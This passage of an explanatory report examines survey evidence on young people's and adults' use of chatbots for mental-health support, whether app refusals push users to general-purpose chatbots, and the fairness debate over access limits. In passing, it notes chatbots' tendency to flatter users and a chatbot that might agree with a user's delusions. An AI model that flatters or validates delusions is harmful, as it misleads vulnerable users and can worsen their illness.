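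A similar registry for chatbots would still lack the two things that made this one strict. There is no blood test for whether a person should use a chatbot at a given time, and no one controls the user's access to every other chatbot.

### Who uses chatbots for mental health?

Many of the people whom a limit would exclude are probably using chatbots already, but surveys disagree about how many use them for support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives the most useful figures on young people. Its nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025, found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That 19.2% represents about 8.2 million young people nationwide, and is nearly the same as the share who had received counseling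 from a mental health professional (19.8%).

About 63% of these users, more than 5 million people, had told nobody about using a chatbot. A parent or doctor who doesn't know about the chatbot can't judge whether it is suitable. About 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's researchers caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people.

Estimates for adults range much more widely, mainly because the questions differ. A poll by the health research group KFF found that 32% of US adults use chatbots for physical or mental health advice, according to DHInsights. A survey for George Mason University in December 2025 found that 53.6% of respondents use AI to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs (OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*). That survey had only 507 participants, and "stress" is broad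 enough to include asking ChatGPT how to relax before a job interview.

Neither figure measures how many users are seriously ill. RAND found that young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to use chatbots, which suggests that people with recognized problems are overrepresented among users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT now has more than a billion users, so that rate would mean at least 700,000 people a week. This number is rough, for the reasons given earlier, but far larger than the number of people with those conditions in any chatbot trial.

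### How many users have no other help?

Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* asked 353 people who had used AI for emotional support what they would do without it. In the September 2025 survey, 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a mental health professional, and 17% said they would have nobody else to talk to. The 17% figure is probably the best available estimate of the share of users who depend on a chatbot alone, though the margin of error for the whole sample was nearly 7 percentage points.

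More than 22% may have been in treatment, because respondents apparently had to choose one answer even if they had both a therapist and a supportive family. The 53% shouldn't be counted as people who have care, since a relative can keep someone company through a bad week but can't diagnose bipolar disorder or adjust medication.

Cost and a shortage of doctors explain part of this use. In the KFF poll, about one in five of those who used chatbots for health advice had no established relationship with a provider, and 19% could not afford traditional care. Young people and those in low-income households were the most likely to give these reasons. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a late-2025 West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past month, 27% said they did not want to pay for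 a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to. More than half of respondents used AI before or after seeing a doctor, so many use it in addition to care. Both surveys also covered physical health, so the figures for depression alone could differ.

### Do restrictions push people to other tools?

The surveys above show that people who lack care use chatbots. This is a reason to expect that people turned away by a purpose-built app will go to ChatGPT, as opponents of limits often assume, but it is only indirect evidence because none of those surveyed had been refused by an app.

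The most direct evidence is Slingshot AI's own survey of former British users of Ash, which found that about 27% had turned to general-purpose AI. But all British users lost access to Ash at once, so the survey covers people who lost an app they already liked, most of whom were probably not severely ill. The same limitation applies to the apps that blocked users in Illinois.

When an app refuses people at the start because of severe symptoms, some may take the refusal as a warning and call a doctor. Others may feel rejected, or go back and give milder answers, as many trial volunteers admit to having done. Their reaction probably depends on how the refusal is worded and whether it comes with an appointment. No study seems to have followed such people.

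Whether a refusal makes people safer depends on where they go next. In an invented example, serious harm happens over a year to 4 in 1,000 severely depressed people who use a therapy app, 6 in 1,000 who use a general-purpose chatbot, 5 in 1,000 who get no support and 2 in 1,000 who see a clinician. If the app refuses 1,000 such people and 270 switch to a general-purpose chatbot, as in Slingshot's survey, the refusal reduces total harm only if at least 424 of the others see a clinician. If only 200 do and the rest get no support, harm rises from 4 cases to about 4.7. If the app instead harmed 10 in 1,000, refusing everyone would be safer even if none of them saw a clinician.

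Better evidence would not be hard to collect. CMS may randomly assign a small share of the people who try to enroll in an ACCESS track to a control group, to measure the model's effect. In the behavioral health track, it could ask both enrollees and the control group whether they had used a general-purpose chatbot for support in the past month. Higher use in the control group would be good evidence that people without access to a program use free software instead. It would not show what happens to people who are refused for being too ill, because the control group is chosen at random. To study them, an app company could randomly give some of the people it turns away a list of phone numbers and others a booked appointment, then check on both groups a month later.

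### The fairness dispute

Critics object that population limits exclude the people who most need help. Because complexity includes social circumstances, a limit based on it will refuse poor people more often. The algorithm that Delgadillo and colleagues tested in England took unemployment into account to offer people more intensive therapy, but a chatbot company could use the same prediction to turn them away. The company would then accept one person and refuse another with identical symptoms because the second had lost a job.

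Members of the FDA's advisory committee raised the opposite worry in 2025, that open access would create a two-tier system in which people with money see therapists and everyone else gets software. If a health plan can point to a chatbot that anyone may use, it has less reason to pay for more therapists. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) found that most of the US adults they surveyed preferred human professionals, although heavy users of AI rated the two almost equally. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that 29% of US adults think chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for stress, while 22% think they mostly help. The gap was wider for loneliness and depression, and about three in ten were unsure.

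Some people already use software as their only treatment. In BARMER's 2023 survey of about 1,700 people who had applied for German health apps for a range of conditions, 53% were having no other treatment and 5.5% were using the app while they waited for treatment to start. This doesn't show that the apps replaced clinicians, because many of those people might otherwise have had no treatment and others may not have wanted any more. To show a two-tier system, a study would have to compare how many people with the same severity and risk see a human clinician in richer and poorer areas.

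The two sides mostly disagree about what to compare a chatbot with. Opponents of limits picture a patient facing an eight-month wait, for whom a fairly good app is better than nothing, while supporters compare the app with the therapist the patient ought to have. Both comparisons are reasonable, but only the first describes what will happen to that patient this month. The second matters more for a government deciding how many therapists to train.

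Supporters of limits have the better argument when the tool itself is dangerous for the person. It is not unfair to keep someone from a chatbot that would agree with their delusions. Refusing someone with stable but severe depression is much harder to defend as protection, because evidence from stepped care suggests that simple treatments still help.

The same refusal also harms some people more than others. If an app turns away a lawyer with severe depression, she can pay a psychiatrist $300 and be seen within days. A warehouse worker with equally severe depression and no insurance is more likely to end up using the free version of ChatGPT. He would then still be relying on software for treatment, but without any screening and with nobody told. A limit therefore protects him only if the refusal comes with an appointment he can afford.
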